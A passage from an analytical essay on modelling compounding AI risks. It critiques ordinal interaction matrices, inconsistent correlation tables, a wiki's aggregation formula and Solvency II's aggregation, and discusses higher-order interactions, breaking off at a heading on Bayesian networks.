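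Organisers of an AI panel could copy this by including some pairs with known answers. For example, they might ask how often two language models give the same wrong answer, which Kim and colleagues have measured, and then give more weight to the experts who come closest. Experts who do well on such technical questions may not be as good at judging links between, say, competition and regulation, but the results would still give most panels more evidence of their experts' accuracy than they have now.

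*Expert-elicitation method for non-parametric joint priors using normalizing flows* (2024) still describes judging dependence as challenging. But leaving the experts out doesn't remove the need for judgement, because someone then has to assume that the risks are independent. *Sequential refined partitioning for probabilistic dependence assessment* (2018) argues that structured expert judgement is the most sensible choice when data are missing and independence isn't a reasonable assumption.

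Panels could make their judgements about AI testable by giving probabilities for dated events, as cross-impact analysis requires. A forecast of how a developer would respond to a rival's release of a stronger model in 2027 can be scored only if that release happens. A panel would therefore need to make many such forecasts before anyone could tell whether its judgements about links were better than chance.

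## What goes wrong when interaction scores are treated as quantities?

Even if experts judge every link well, an analyst can spoil the result by adding or multiplying their scores. The words "weak", "moderate" and "strong" only rank the links. Treating them as 1, 2 and 3 assumes that a strong link counts exactly as much as three weak ones, which the experts usually had no chance to accept or reject.

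### The spacing between the grades

Suppose one risk has a single strong link, with grades (3, 0, 0), and another has three weak ones, with grades (1, 1, 1). Their row sums tie at 3. But the analyst could have chosen other numbers for the same four words:

| Numbers for none, weak, moderate, strong | One strong link | Three weak links | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 | Tie |
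| 0, 1, 3, 9 | 9 | 3 | One strong link |
| 0, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 6 | Three weak links |

All three codes keep the words in order and use 0 for no link, so the experts' answers fit each equally well. Someone who thinks strong effects are many times larger than weak ones would prefer the second code, and someone who thinks the existence of a link matters most would prefer the third.

Some comparisons don't depend on the code. The analyst can find them by sorting each risk's grades from highest to lowest and comparing two risks place by place. If one risk's grades are at least as high in every place, its sum is at least as high under any code. In the four-risk example used earlier for MICMAC and DEMATEL, the sorted grades are (3, 2, 1) for dangerous capabilities and (3, 1, 1) for competitive dynamics, so dangerous capabilities have the greater direct influence under any code. The two-step ranking,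 in which competitive dynamics come first, doesn't depend on the code either. If weak, moderate and strong links are worth $a$, $b$ and $c$, competitive dynamics lead by $(c-a)(c-a+b)$, which is positive as long as a strong link is worth more than a weak one.

DEMATEL's "prominence" (influence plus dependence) is less robust. Repeating the calculation with the other two codes gives:

| Code | Competitive dynamics | Dangerous capabilities |
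|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2.62 | 2.63 |
| 0, 1, 3, 9 | 2.17 | 2.31 |
| 0, 2, 3, 4 | 3.22 | 3.00 |

With the third code, competitive dynamics become the most prominent risk by a clear margin, although no expert has changed a grade.

Averaging across experts has the same weakness. Five experts graded the earlier link 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3, for a mean of 0.6. If all five grade another link 1, its mean is 1 and it looks stronger. With the code 0, 1, 3, 9, the 3 becomes a 9, so the means are 1.8 and 1 and the first link looks stronger. The medians, "none" and "weak", keep their order under any code that keeps the grades in order.

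The simplest precaution is to rerun the analysis with two or three different codes and report which rankings change. An analyst can also ask the experts how many weak links would matter as much as one strong link. If they answer "about five", a risk with one strong link should rank above a risk with three weak ones. The analyst can also define each grade as a probability, as engineers do for human error, but the experts need these definitions before they start grading, because probabilities assigned to the grades afterwards are just another code.

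### The same objection to likelihood-severity grids

Critics of likelihood-severity grids have made similar arguments for years. Cox (2008) argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%, and sometimes gives the smaller risk the higher rating.

The second problem appears even in a two-by-two grid. Suppose likelihood counts as high above 50% and severity counts as high above $50 million. Risk A has a 55% chance of costing $10 million, and risk B has a 45% chance of costing $45 million. A is high in likelihood and low in severity, while B is low in both, so A gets the higher rating. But the expected loss is $5.5 million for A and about $20 million for B. Cox warns that grids can do worse than random choice when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated,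 meaning that more likely risks tend to be less severe.

Interaction scores lose information in the same way. An expert might call a link "strong" whether it raises the chance of a cyberattack from 1% to 20% or from 10% to 90%, and the arithmetic then treats the two links as equal. A row sum also requires an assumption about how many weak links make up for a strong one, whereas a coloured grid can assign a priority to each combination of words without adding anything up.

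*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing grids with fully quantitative assessment, using probability distributions and ratio scales, on which twice the number means twice the amount. This would remove the spacing problem. But the quantities for links between AI risks would still come mostly from experts, whose estimates of dependence can be far off.

Talbot (2018), a writer on risk management, defends the grids. He accepts that they have many limitations and can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them, but values them for keeping workshops on track and prompting discussion that he thinks is sometimes more useful than the rating. In a later reply to the critics, he agrees with most of their findings but objects that they examine grids separately from the inputs. He compares this to a laboratory study of a drug's lethal dose, which doesn't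 reflect how people use the drug.

That is a reasonable defence of filling in a table together. A group that argues about whether a race between developers weakens security may learn something even if the grade it settles on is crude. The defence is weaker for calculations like MICMAC's, which an analyst runs after the discussion and which can reorder the risks for reasons the group never considered. Cox also points out that little rigorous research has tested whether grids improve decisions, and a useful discussion is not a substitute for that research.

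### Correlations that can't all be true

Correlations run from −1 to 1 and have a fixed meaning, so they avoid the problem of spacing. But they constrain one another. If risk A has correlation $a$ with B and $b$ with C, then the correlation $c$ between B and C must satisfy

$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} \;\le\; c \;\le\; ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

With $a = b = 0.9$, the minimum is the 0.62 mentioned earlier, so an expert who enters 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has given three correlations that can't all hold. If B and C are both very strongly correlated with A, they can't be nearly uncorrelated with each other.

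It is easy to choose correlations that cannot all hold at once. *Analysis of a five-factor capital market model* (2022) calculates that three correlations picked at random between −1 and 1 are compatible only about 62% of the time ($\pi^2/16$). The share drops to about 18% for the six correlations among four risks, and to 2% for the ten among five risks. Experts don't answer at random, so they should do better, but they also have many more pairs to keep consistent.

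Filling blank cells with zeros can also make a table impossible. Suppose A has a correlation of 0.8 with B and 0.7 with C, and nobody has assessed the correlation between B and C. Entering zero breaks the rule, because the lowest possible value is 0.13. Zero is allowed only if $a^2 + b^2 \le 1$. *Sensitivity Analysis for Inference with Partially Identifiable Covariance Matrices* (2013) discusses the equivalent problem in statistics, where two variables never appear in the same dataset. The usual recommendation is to set $c = ab$, here 0.56, which assumes that B and C are related only through A. But any other value in the possible range fits the data equally well.

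For events that either happen or don't, even a single correlation can be impossible. As *Bernoulli amputation* (2024) sets out, the probabilities of the two events limit how high it can go. Writing $p$ for the smaller probability and $q$ for the larger,

$$\rho_{\max} = \frac{p - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}$$

If one event has a 1% probability and another has a 10% probability, their correlation can't exceed 0.30. An expert who enters 0.5, meaning "moderately related", implies a 1.6% chance that both happen, even though one of them has only a 1% chance of happening. The limit matters most for pairs with very different probabilities, such as a common security failure and a rare catastrophe.

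### A published set of coefficients

The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI and the long-term future, has a page called "Risk Interaction Matrix Model" that assigns coefficients to interactions between AI risks and combines them into a total. The page is useful here as an example of the calculation, not as evidence about the risks.

Language models write the whole wiki, mainly Claude through Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. The wiki's founder calls it early and experimental, somewhere between an official wiki and a personal project, and warns that any percentage or grade without a citation may well be Claude's guess.

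The page includes a table for five risks whose entries, read as correlations, could all be true at once. This is worth checking but easy to satisfy, since a table with zeros for every pair would also pass. The page doesn't link to a study that produced the coefficients, so readers can't tell whether they are better than guesses. Some of the values, which go up to +2.4, also exceed the page's own scale, which ends at +2.

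The page cites a RAND report for a claim about interaction effects and total portfolio risk, meaning the combined risk from everything on the list. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2023) examines whether language models could help someone plan a biological attack. Its abstract reports preliminary findings that AI can generate concerning text and says that the practical effect needs further research. Neither the abstract nor the wiki's summary of the report, in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, mentions interactions between risks or a total risk. The summary page rates the report as high quality because of its publisher, but that rating doesn't show that the report supports the claim.

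### Splitting the same harm into more risks

The formula on the Longterm Wiki's page would be a problem even with well-founded coefficients. It adds up the severities and then adds an extra amount for each pair:

$$\text{total} = \sum_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} c_{ij}\sqrt{s_i s_j}$$

Here $s_i$ is the severity of risk $i$ and $c_{ij}$ is the coefficient for the pair. Two risks with a severity of 100 each and a coefficient of 0.5 have a total of $100 + 100 + 50 = 250$.

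Now suppose that $n$ risks are equally severe and every pair has the same coefficient $c$. The total, as a multiple of the plain sum, is

$$1 + \frac{c\,(n-1)}{2}$$

With $c = 0.5$, the total for four risks is 1.75 times their plain sum. If someone divides the same harm among 24 narrower risks, the total rises to 6.75 times the plain sum, which is almost four times as high as before even though the danger hasn't changed.

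This happens because the number of pairs rises from 6 to 276, or 46 times as many, while the square root for each pair falls only to a sixth, so the amount added to the plain sum becomes nearly eight times as large. With 60 risks, the total would be 15.75 times the plain sum.

An assessor could cancel the effect by lowering the coefficients. If the assessor splits each of the four risks into six equal parts, the total stays the same when pairs of parts from the same risk have a coefficient of 0 and all other pairs have 0.083 instead of 0.5. But experts have no reason to know this, and if they think that competition "moderately" worsens security failures, they will probably give a similar answer whether the list has four entries or 24. A coefficient in this formula depends on the list as well as on the risks, so an assessor can't reuse it with another taxonomy.

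Replacing the square root with the plain product $s_i s_j$ would solve this problem, because the extra amount from links between the original risks wouldn't change when an assessor splits them. But the coefficient would then depend on the units. Two losses of $100 million have a product of 10,000 if the assessor counts in millions and 0.01 if the assessor counts in billions, so the same coefficient would add $5 billion in the first case and $5 million in the second. The square root avoids this because it has the same units as the severities. If the severities are grades from 1 to 5, neither version gives a meaningful total.

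Small negative coefficients can even make the total harm negative. If 24 equal risks slightly reduce one another, with a coefficient of −0.1 for every pair, the total is −0.15 times the plain sum.

### How insurance supervisors combine risks

Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurance companies, also combines risks with a table of pairs. An insurer must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of years. It first calculates a separate amount for each type of risk, called a capital charge, and then combines the charges:

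$$\text{total} = \sqrt{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \rho_{ij}\, C_i\, C_j}$$

Here $C_i$ is the charge for risk $i$ and $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation parameter for risks $i$ and $j$, with $\rho_{ii} = 1$. Two charges of 100 combine to 141 if the parameter is 0, 173 if it is 0.5, and 200 if it is 1. The total cannot exceed the sum of the charges.

The Longterm Wiki's formula gives 250 for the same two risks at 0.5, because its coefficient stands for amplification, meaning extra harm on top of the sum. Solvency II starts from the sum of the losses and uses the correlation to decide how much to subtract, since the losses seldom all occur together. Moving a 0.5 from Solvency II's formula to the wiki's would turn a 13% reduction into a 25% increase.

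Dividing the same total into more equal parts affects the insurance formula too, but in the opposite direction and much less. With 0.5 for every pair, the results as multiples of the plain sum are:

| Number of equal parts | Longterm Wiki formula | Solvency II formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 0.79 |
| 24 | 6.75 | 0.72 |
| 60 | 15.75 | 0.71 |

The insurance result can't fall below 0.707, however long the list. An assessor can also easily restore the original total exactly by giving parts of the same risk a correlation of 1 with each other. Solvency II also combines risks in stages. It first combines seven kinds of life insurance risk into one life charge, then combines that with the charges for market losses, defaults by business partners, health insurance and other insurance. Splitting one of the seven would change the life charge but wouldn't add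 any pairs at the upper level. An assessor could do the same with the MIT taxonomy by first combining the subdomains within each of its seven domains.

### Where the insurance numbers come from

CEIOPS (2010), the committee of European insurance supervisors that advised on the rules, found no suitable data for the correlations between life insurance risks, so it based them on expert opinion and published its reasons. For example, an insurer loses money on life insurance if customers die early and on pensions if they live long. If one person had both kinds of policy, the gain on one could completely offset the loss on the other, which would suggest a correlation of −1. But the people with life insurance may be young and those with pensions old, and insurers may update the two sets of mortality statistics at different times. CEIOPS therefore chose −0.25.

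It chose 0.5 where it expected a "medium" link, such as the one between a wave of cancelled policies and higher administrative costs, and 0.25 where it expected a low one. All the parameters it proposed are multiples of a quarter. So the supervisors also turned words into numbers, and another committee might have turned "medium" into 0.4. But unlike a grade, a parameter in this formula has a financial effect that insurers can calculate and dispute.

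The choice of parameters greatly affects the total. CEIOPS calculates that the combined total for five equal charges is 55% lower if every parameter is 0 than if every parameter is 1. The full set of parameters it proposed for market risks would have raised the capital for those risks by about 26%.

For market risks, CEIOPS had data. At first it relied mainly on the financial crisis of 2008, when share prices, property prices and interest rates fell together, although some of these had shown little connection in ordinary years. When insurers objected that one crisis wasn't enough, it added statistical tests and lowered one parameter, for property prices and credit spreads (the extra interest that risky borrowers pay), from 0.75 to 0.5. It also compared the whole table with 12 years of market data for a typical insurer. Spreading losses over different risks reduced the capital needed by 17.3%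 in the data, and by 16% according to the table it had first proposed. The figures are close, but 12 years is a short record for estimating a loss that should occur once in 200 years.

A minority of the committee's members still wanted to keep the parameter for interest rates and share prices at 0, because they thought the evidence was incomplete and the effect on insurers large. CEIOPS's *Summary of Comments on Consultation Paper 74* records that one respondent from the insurance industry asked why the parameters for concentration risk, the danger of investing too much in one company, were so high. The supervisors revised them. The same respondent suggested that insurers should report how much their results change with different correlations. This would be good practice for AI risk matrices too.

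### Why the parameters aren't really correlations

Even with perfect data, the true correlation can be the wrong number to put in the insurance formula. The formula is exact for normal distributions and a few related ones, but insurance losses are often skewed, with many small losses and a few huge ones. Losses that are nearly unrelated in ordinary years may also become closely related in terrible ones.

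CEIOPS gives an example with two independent risks, each of which can cause a loss of at most 0.2 because another company covers the rest. Each risk needs capital of 0.2. With a correlation of 0, the formula gives 0.28 for both together, but a simulation gives 0.34. To match the simulation, the correlation parameter has to be 0.445, although the true correlation is zero. With a higher limit on the losses, the right parameter would be negative.

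CEIOPS therefore recommended choosing each parameter to bring the combined capital as close as possible to the true one-in-200-year loss. Its successor, EIOPA, repeated this aim in *The underlying assumptions in the standard formula for the Solvency Capital Requirement* (2014). The document lists the assumption that linear correlations can fully capture the dependence between risks, but explains that linear correlations are inappropriate in many circumstances. EIOPA published these assumptions so that each insurer could check whether its business departs from them.

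Choosing parameters this way requires at least a rough idea of the combined loss. For AI risks, nobody has a record of combined catastrophic losses, so an assessor who borrows the formula can't tell whether 0.25 or 0.5 gives the more accurate total.

For some losses, the formula gives the wrong total whatever the parameter's value. Suppose two independent risks each have a 0.4% chance per year of costing $100 billion. Each is too rare to affect the worst loss in 99.5% of years, so each has a charge of zero, and the formula gives a total of zero. But the chance of at least one disaster is about 0.8%, which is above the 0.5% limit, so the correct total is $100 billion. A formula designed for moderately rare losses can therefore miss the extremely rare and severe losses that worry many people about AI.

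The formula also can't represent amplification. CEIOPS observed that in 2008 a fall in one market made the falls in others worse. If two risks would each cause a loss of 100 alone but 300 together, the formula still gives a total of at most 200, because a correlation can't exceed 1. The supervisors would have to include the extra loss in the charge for each separate risk.

Finally, the formula can produce a normal-looking result even when the correlations are incoherent. Three charges of 100 with correlations of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, which cannot all hold at once, combine to 261. An analyst has to test the correlation table separately before using it.

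The insurance parameters are still changing. CEIOPS had proposed a correlation of 0.5 with the other market risks for both currency risk and concentration risk, but the current table, as reproduced by the law firm Ashurst, has 0.25 for currency risk and 0 for concentration risk. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/269* (2026) changes the correlation between credit spreads and falling interest rates, from 0.5 to 0.25 according to PwC's *New methodology for computing SCR IRR*. Once the new rules apply, on 30 January 2027 according to Lexis+, a charge of 100 for each of these two risks will combine to 158 instead of 173.

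## What can a table of pairs not show about compounding?

Even if experts knew the exact probability of each AI risk in a risk interaction matrix and of each pair occurring together, they couldn't calculate the chance that three of them occur together. They also might not know which risk to prevent, because different chains of cause and effect can produce the same entries.

### Three risks with the same pairs

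Take three risks, A, B and C, that each have a 50% chance of occurring. Every pair is independent, so any two occur together 25% of the time. These figures fill a table of pairs completely. Now write $t$ for the chance that all three occur. The other probabilities follow from it:

$$P(\text{A and B without C}) = \tfrac14 - t$$
$$P(\text{A alone}) = \tfrac12 - \tfrac14 - \tfrac14 + t = t$$
$$P(\text{none}) = 1 - \tfrac32 + \tfrac34 - t = \tfrac14 - t$$

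The same holds for the other pairs and for B or C alone. No probability can be negative, so $t$ can be anything from 0 to 25%. Here are the two extremes, with full independence in the middle:

| Number of risks that occur | All three never coincide | Fully independent | All three coincide as often as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Exactly one | 0% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Exactly two | 75% | 37.5% | 0% |
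| All three | 0% | 12.5% | 25% |

The left-hand column is a standard example in research on higher-order interactions, which are effects of three or more things that pairs can't account for. Pérez-Reche (2026), in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, builds it from two coin tosses and a third variable that equals 1 when exactly one of the tosses does. Any two of the variables determine the third, but no single variable gives any information about another. The right-hand column reverses the rule, so C occurs unless exactly one of A and B does.

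If the three risks do an extra $100 billion of damage only when all of them occur, the expected extra damage in the three cases is zero, $12.5 billion and $25 billion, even though the table of pairs is identical in each.

A zero in such a table can also hide a strong link. In the left-hand column, exactly one of A and B occurs whenever C does, and otherwise they occur together or not at all. A and B are perfectly linked, but C reverses the direction of the link, and the two directions cancel out. Similarly, a race between AI developers might weaken regulation in quiet years and strengthen it after a serious accident, and an assessor who averaged over both would see no link.

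The gap between the risk that pairs suggest and the risk of total failure can be much larger for a stack of safeguards. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and are fully independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion attacks. Suppose instead that, out of 100 attacks, one defeats all ten safeguards, 90 defeat a single safeguard (nine for each), and nine defeat none. Each safeguard still fails ten times in 100, and each pair fails together once in 100, as expected under independence. Yet the chance of total failure is 1%, a hundred million times higher than if the safeguards were fully independent. The example is contrived, since no attack defeats between two and nine safeguards, but a tester who checked only pairs would find nothing wrong with this stack.

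### One cell, two causes

Suppose a power company and a phone network both use AI to run their equipment. In any year, each has a 20% chance of a major outage, and there's a 16% chance that both have one. One explanation is propagation, where a power cut leaves the phone masts without electricity. In that case the phone network might fail in 80% of the years with a power cut and in 5% of the others. The other explanation is a common cause. Both companies use the same model, and its developer releases a faulty update in 25% of years. In those years, each company has an 80% chance of an outage, independently of the other. In the remaining years, neither has an outage.

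| | Power cut causes phone outage | Faulty update causes both |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a power cut | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of a phone outage | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of both | 16% | 16% |
| Chance of a phone outage if engineers prevent the power cut | 5% | 20% |

The entries for the pair are the same under either explanation, but the remedies differ. Backup batteries for the phone masts would help only if the power cut is the cause, and testing each update before installing it would help only if the update is the cause.

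Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) draw this distinction in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which analyses how AI failures could spread through civilisation. They add that both patterns can occur in the same crisis, and that a correlation doesn't demonstrate a cascade. Their analysis is conceptual, and they don't estimate how common either pattern is.

A directed matrix can at least record which explanation the experts believe, with an arrow from the power cut to the phone outage. But a count of past outages can't confirm the arrow, because both explanations predict the same counts. Pérez-Reche lists three kinds of evidence that could separate direct interactions from hidden causes: observing the suspected cause, recording events in enough detail to see their order, and intervening to break the suspected link. Here, investigators could check whether the phones failed before or after the electricity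 did, or see what happens when one company switches to another model. (Another model may still make many of the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found.)

### When many organisations use one model

The same problem grows with the number of organisations. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, warn that a minor defect in a foundation model, a general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks, can spread everywhere people use it. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) distinguishes the failure of one widely adopted model from the synchronised failure of several models. In a matrix, both could appear as the same correlations between the organisations.

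Those correlations don't determine how large the worst case is. Suppose ten organisations each have a 20% chance of an outage, and each pair has a 16% chance of failing together, as before. If faulty updates are the cause, all ten fail in about 2.7% of years ($0.25 \times 0.8^{10}$). But the same figures for pairs would also be possible if every joint outage hit all ten, which would happen in 16% of years, or if at least one organisation always stayed up. With three organisations, the chance that all of them fail together must be between 12% and 16%. Strong links between pairs therefore limit what can happen to a small group much more than what can happen to a large one.

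Adding a row for "faulty update to the shared model" would help a great deal. Once it is known whether the update is faulty, the organisations in this example fail independently, so the links from that row account for all the dependence between their failures. More generally, Pérez-Reche explains that leaving out something that affects several variables can create an apparent group interaction among those that remain, and that putting it back can reduce the interaction to pairs. Part of this apparent limit of pairwise tables may therefore come from a badly chosen list of risks.

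Safeguards are easy to leave off the list because they aren't risks. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that protective arrangements in different areas may depend on the same communications, infrastructure, institutions or sources of information. A cyberattack on hospitals and a wave of false information about a bank may be unrelated, so an assessor leaves their cell blank. But if the same emergency office must handle both, each makes the other harder to contain.

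### Thresholds

Shared safeguards often have limited capacity, so three risks together can overwhelm a safeguard that could handle any two of them. Suppose a government has 100 cybersecurity specialists and each of three possible attacks would occupy 40 of them. Any two attacks would need 80 specialists, which the government has, but all three at once would need 120. An expert who considered the attacks two at a time would correctly report that no pair overwhelms the defence, and the table would not show the shortage.

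A threshold doesn't have to be sharp to have this effect. Sienicki and Sienicki illustrate gradual thresholds with an S-shaped formula for a danger score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}, \qquad u = a + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} c_{ij}\, x_i x_j$$

Here each $x_i$ measures a factor such as a system's access to other computers, $w_i$ is its weight, and $c_{ij}$ is the interaction between two factors. Suppose $a$ is −6, each factor that is present adds 3, and every $c_{ij}$ is zero:

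| Factors present | Score | Increase from the last factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | – |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

The equation contains no interaction terms, but a factor adds almost ten times as much to the score if another is already present. An expert who grades a link therefore needs to know which other factors to assume are present. If half the panel imagines an otherwise calm world and the other half imagines a crisis, they may give different grades without disagreeing. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that neither the equation's form nor its coefficients come from data, so it illustrates how a threshold might work but can't show where one lies.

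### Delay

A cell that contains "strong" or even "80%" usually doesn't record how long the effect takes. Speed matters most when damage spreads from system to system. Kolt and colleagues argue that the harm from waiting then often multiplies, while the downsides of acting early, for example by adding guardrails after worrying interim test results, often just add up. If the number of affected systems doubles every day, waiting ten days for better evidence lets it grow about a thousandfold.

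They compare this to a pandemic, in which closing borders is most useful early, when the evidence is weakest. Their argument justifies early action only against harms that spread this way. They suggest checking how interconnected AI systems are before lowering the standard of evidence, because regulators have more time when a system has few connections to others. An assessor can record the delay next to each link, but MICMAC, DEMATEL and the other procedures that combine links treat quick and slow links alike.

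### Feedback and people's responses

Some links get stronger or weaker as events unfold. Sienicki and Sienicki give the example of a communications failure that hinders emergency teams, which delays repairs and prolongs the failure. Kolt and colleagues describe a loop in which an AI system might control the water supply that cools the data centres on which AI systems run.

The most detailed example is in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS. It describes an imagined welfare state in which some AI agents handle applications for government offices and others represent citizens. An agent wrongly flags someone as likely to commit fraud. Other offices' agents reuse the flag, and their agreement looks like confirmation, although they share the same data and design. Investigators then concentrate on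 flagged people and find more violations among them, simply because they look harder. Those findings justify even more scrutiny.

The citizens' responses change the system again. Some stop applying for benefits or withhold information. The agents may treat this as suspicious, or as a sign that fewer people need help, in which case the government cuts the budget. Each person acts sensibly, but together they reinforce what they are trying to avoid. An expert might grade the link between a wrong mark and the loss of benefits as weak on the first day but strong after several years of this.

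The scenario is a projection, but parts of it have happened. Darius and colleagues draw on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that the authorities used only in poor neighbourhoods, and on Australia's Robodebt scheme, which a Royal Commission called "neither fair nor legal". People in the Netherlands also opposed the loop by organising a public campaign against SyRI. A matrix built on the assumption that everyone would put up with the system would have left out both the Royal Commission and the campaign.

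Darius and colleagues draw on their scenarios and earlier research to compile a taxonomy of 17 risks in seven groups, several of which would be hard to enter in a static table. "Start-up risks" arise when early decisions shape everything that follows, while "limit risks" appear only after a system has run for a long time. "Exit risks" arise when participants lose trust and leave. "Complexification risks" do no harm by themselves but combine simpler problems into larger ones, for example when components that are safe individually become unsafe together. These would make little sense as rows in a matrix, because each is about how the other rows combine. The taxonomy is exploratory and doesn't estimate how likely any of the 17 risks are.

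### Are pairs good enough in practice?

One can defend pairwise tables as a reasonable compromise. The 24 MIT subdomains form 2,024 triples and 10,626 sets of four, far too many to score. If most compounding involves only two risks, leaving out larger sets misses little of it.

Software failures provide some support for this. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, by Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, compares studies of how many conditions must hold at once to trigger a fault. In 109 medical device recalls, testing every pair of settings could have detected 97% of the faults, and the most complex fault needed four conditions. In early versions of a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and no failure needed more than six.

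Pairs cover most software faults, but in these examples they miss between 3% and almost 30%. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* concludes that testing all pairs is not enough and recommends testing combinations of four to six conditions for strong assurance. These percentages count every fault equally, regardless of how much damage it did. Kuhn and colleagues caution that the approach may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events, and they mention the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, which failed after a complex series of events. AI risks in society depend heavily on the sequence of events, so they may resemble the spacecraft's failure more than the medical devices' faults.

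### What brain cells reveal about pairs

Researchers have tested pairwise models most thoroughly on nerve cells, because they can record thousands of moments in which each cell either fires or doesn't. In *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*, Schneidman, Berry and colleagues recorded 40 cells in a salamander's retina. Most pairs were almost independent, with 90% of the correlations between −0.02 and 0.1. If the cells had been completely independent, ten of them would have fired within the same fiftieth of a second about once every three weeks. This happened several times a minute.

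They then asked whether the weak links between pairs could explain such large joint events. Infinitely many models fit the same pairs, so they chose the one with maximum entropy, which is the most random distribution that matches the measured frequencies:

$$P(\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_N) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i\sigma_i + \tfrac12\sum_{i \ne j} J_{ij}\sigma_i\sigma_j\Big)$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is 1 if cell $i$ fires and −1 if it doesn't, $h_i$ sets how often it fires, $J_{ij}$ links cells $i$ and $j$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For groups of ten cells, this model captured about 90% of the total correlation.

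The result supports pairwise tables, but it is also a reason to keep the weak links in them. Someone who applied a cut-off to the retina's correlations would have deleted nearly all of them and concluded that large joint events almost never happen. An analyst who removes weak links from a matrix of AI risks could make the same mistake.

The method also assumes no three-way effects beyond what the pairs imply. For the three risks at the start of this section, it gives a 12.5% chance that all three occur, which is correct if the risks are fully independent. If the true chance is 0% or 25%, the table of pairs does not show the error.

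### Small groups and large ones

Success with ten cells doesn't guarantee success with more. Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2008), in *Pairwise maximum entropy models for studying large biological systems*, measured the error of a pairwise model on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (no better than assuming independence). They proved that, as long as events are rare, the error for $N$ elements is approximately

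$$\Delta_N \approx k\,(N-2)\,p$$

where $p$ is the average probability of an event and $k$ depends on the correlations. The formula holds when $N$ is much smaller than $1/p$. In that range a pairwise model tends to look good whatever the true system is like, because three events seldom coincide, and its success is no evidence about larger systems.

By the same reasoning, if each risk has a 1% chance of starting in a given month, the crossover is at about 100 risks. A list of 24 is well below that, so a pairwise model could fit the monthly record well even if its predictions were badly wrong for the rare months when several risks start together, which might account for most of the damage.

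Later work on the retina confirms that pairs are not always enough. Hegade (2026) notes in *Higher-order interactions renormalize the thermodynamic signature of neural population codes* that describing about 100 retinal cells responding to natural scenes takes interactions beyond pairs. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) compares groups of 100 cells chosen to have nearly the same average activity and pairwise correlations, and reports that these statistics don't guarantee the success of a maximum-entropy model. A risk assessor therefore can't tell from the entries in a finished matrix whether pairs are enough.

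### Conditions that favour pairs

Pairwise models can work well even when every true interaction involves three or four elements. Merchan and Nemenman (2015), in *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models*, simulated random networks of this kind with up to 22 elements. The pairwise fit was poor for some networks but very good when the interactions were so dense and strong that only a few states of the whole network were likely.

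Suppose, for example, that C occurs when exactly one of A and B does, and D occurs when exactly one of B and C does. Then D always matches A. The two three-way rules together produce a perfect link between A and D, even though neither rule includes both. A table of pairs would show that link, and a reader could use it to predict D correctly from A, but might wrongly conclude that A acts on D directly.

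A table of pairs also works well when influences simply add up. In Pérez-Reche's example of contagion in groups, links between pairs reproduce the process exactly if each infected member passes on the disease independently, so that two are twice as infectious as one, but fixed links don't if infection requires two infected members at once. Similarly, each AI company that skips a safety test might add its own pressure on rivals to do the same, or a company might give in only once several rivals have. In the second case, a matrix that pairs the companies would understate the danger of several acting together.

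A pairwise model can predict the right long-run result but the wrong path to it. Arenas, Battiston and Gabrielli (2026), in *When higher-order interactions matter*, discuss simulations in which a single adjustment to the pairwise infection rate closely reproduced the final level of an epidemic with group infections, but not its course. Matching both required a rate that changed over time. They argue that reducing groups to pairs doesn't simplify a model if the links then need complicated rules to reproduce the group effects. Whether pairs are adequate therefore depends on the question. A government that needs to know how quickly a crisis will grow needs more from a model than a government that only wants to know the final outcome.

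Assessors can check some triples without scoring all 2,024. For each link they mark, they could ask whether a third risk would make it much stronger, remove it or reverse it. If they mark about 110 of the 552 directed links between the MIT subdomains, that adds about 110 questions. They could then notice that a race weakens regulation only until there is an accident, provided they had marked the link between the race and regulation. They would miss three risks like A, B and C, because there are no links between them to ask about.

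## Which other methods model compounding risks, and what do they need?

Ten risks that each either occur or don't can combine in 1,024 ways. A complete description needs 1,023 probabilities, one for each combination except the last, which follows from the rest. A matrix for the same ten risks has 45 pairs, too few to determine how often three or more risks occur together. Other methods either add assumptions about how the risks are related or report a range of possible probabilities.

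| | 10 risks | 24 risks |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in a matrix | 45 | 276 |
| Probabilities in a Bayesian network with at most two direct causes per risk | up to 35 | up to 91 |
| Probabilities in a complete description | 1,023 | 16,777,215 |

### Bayesian networks

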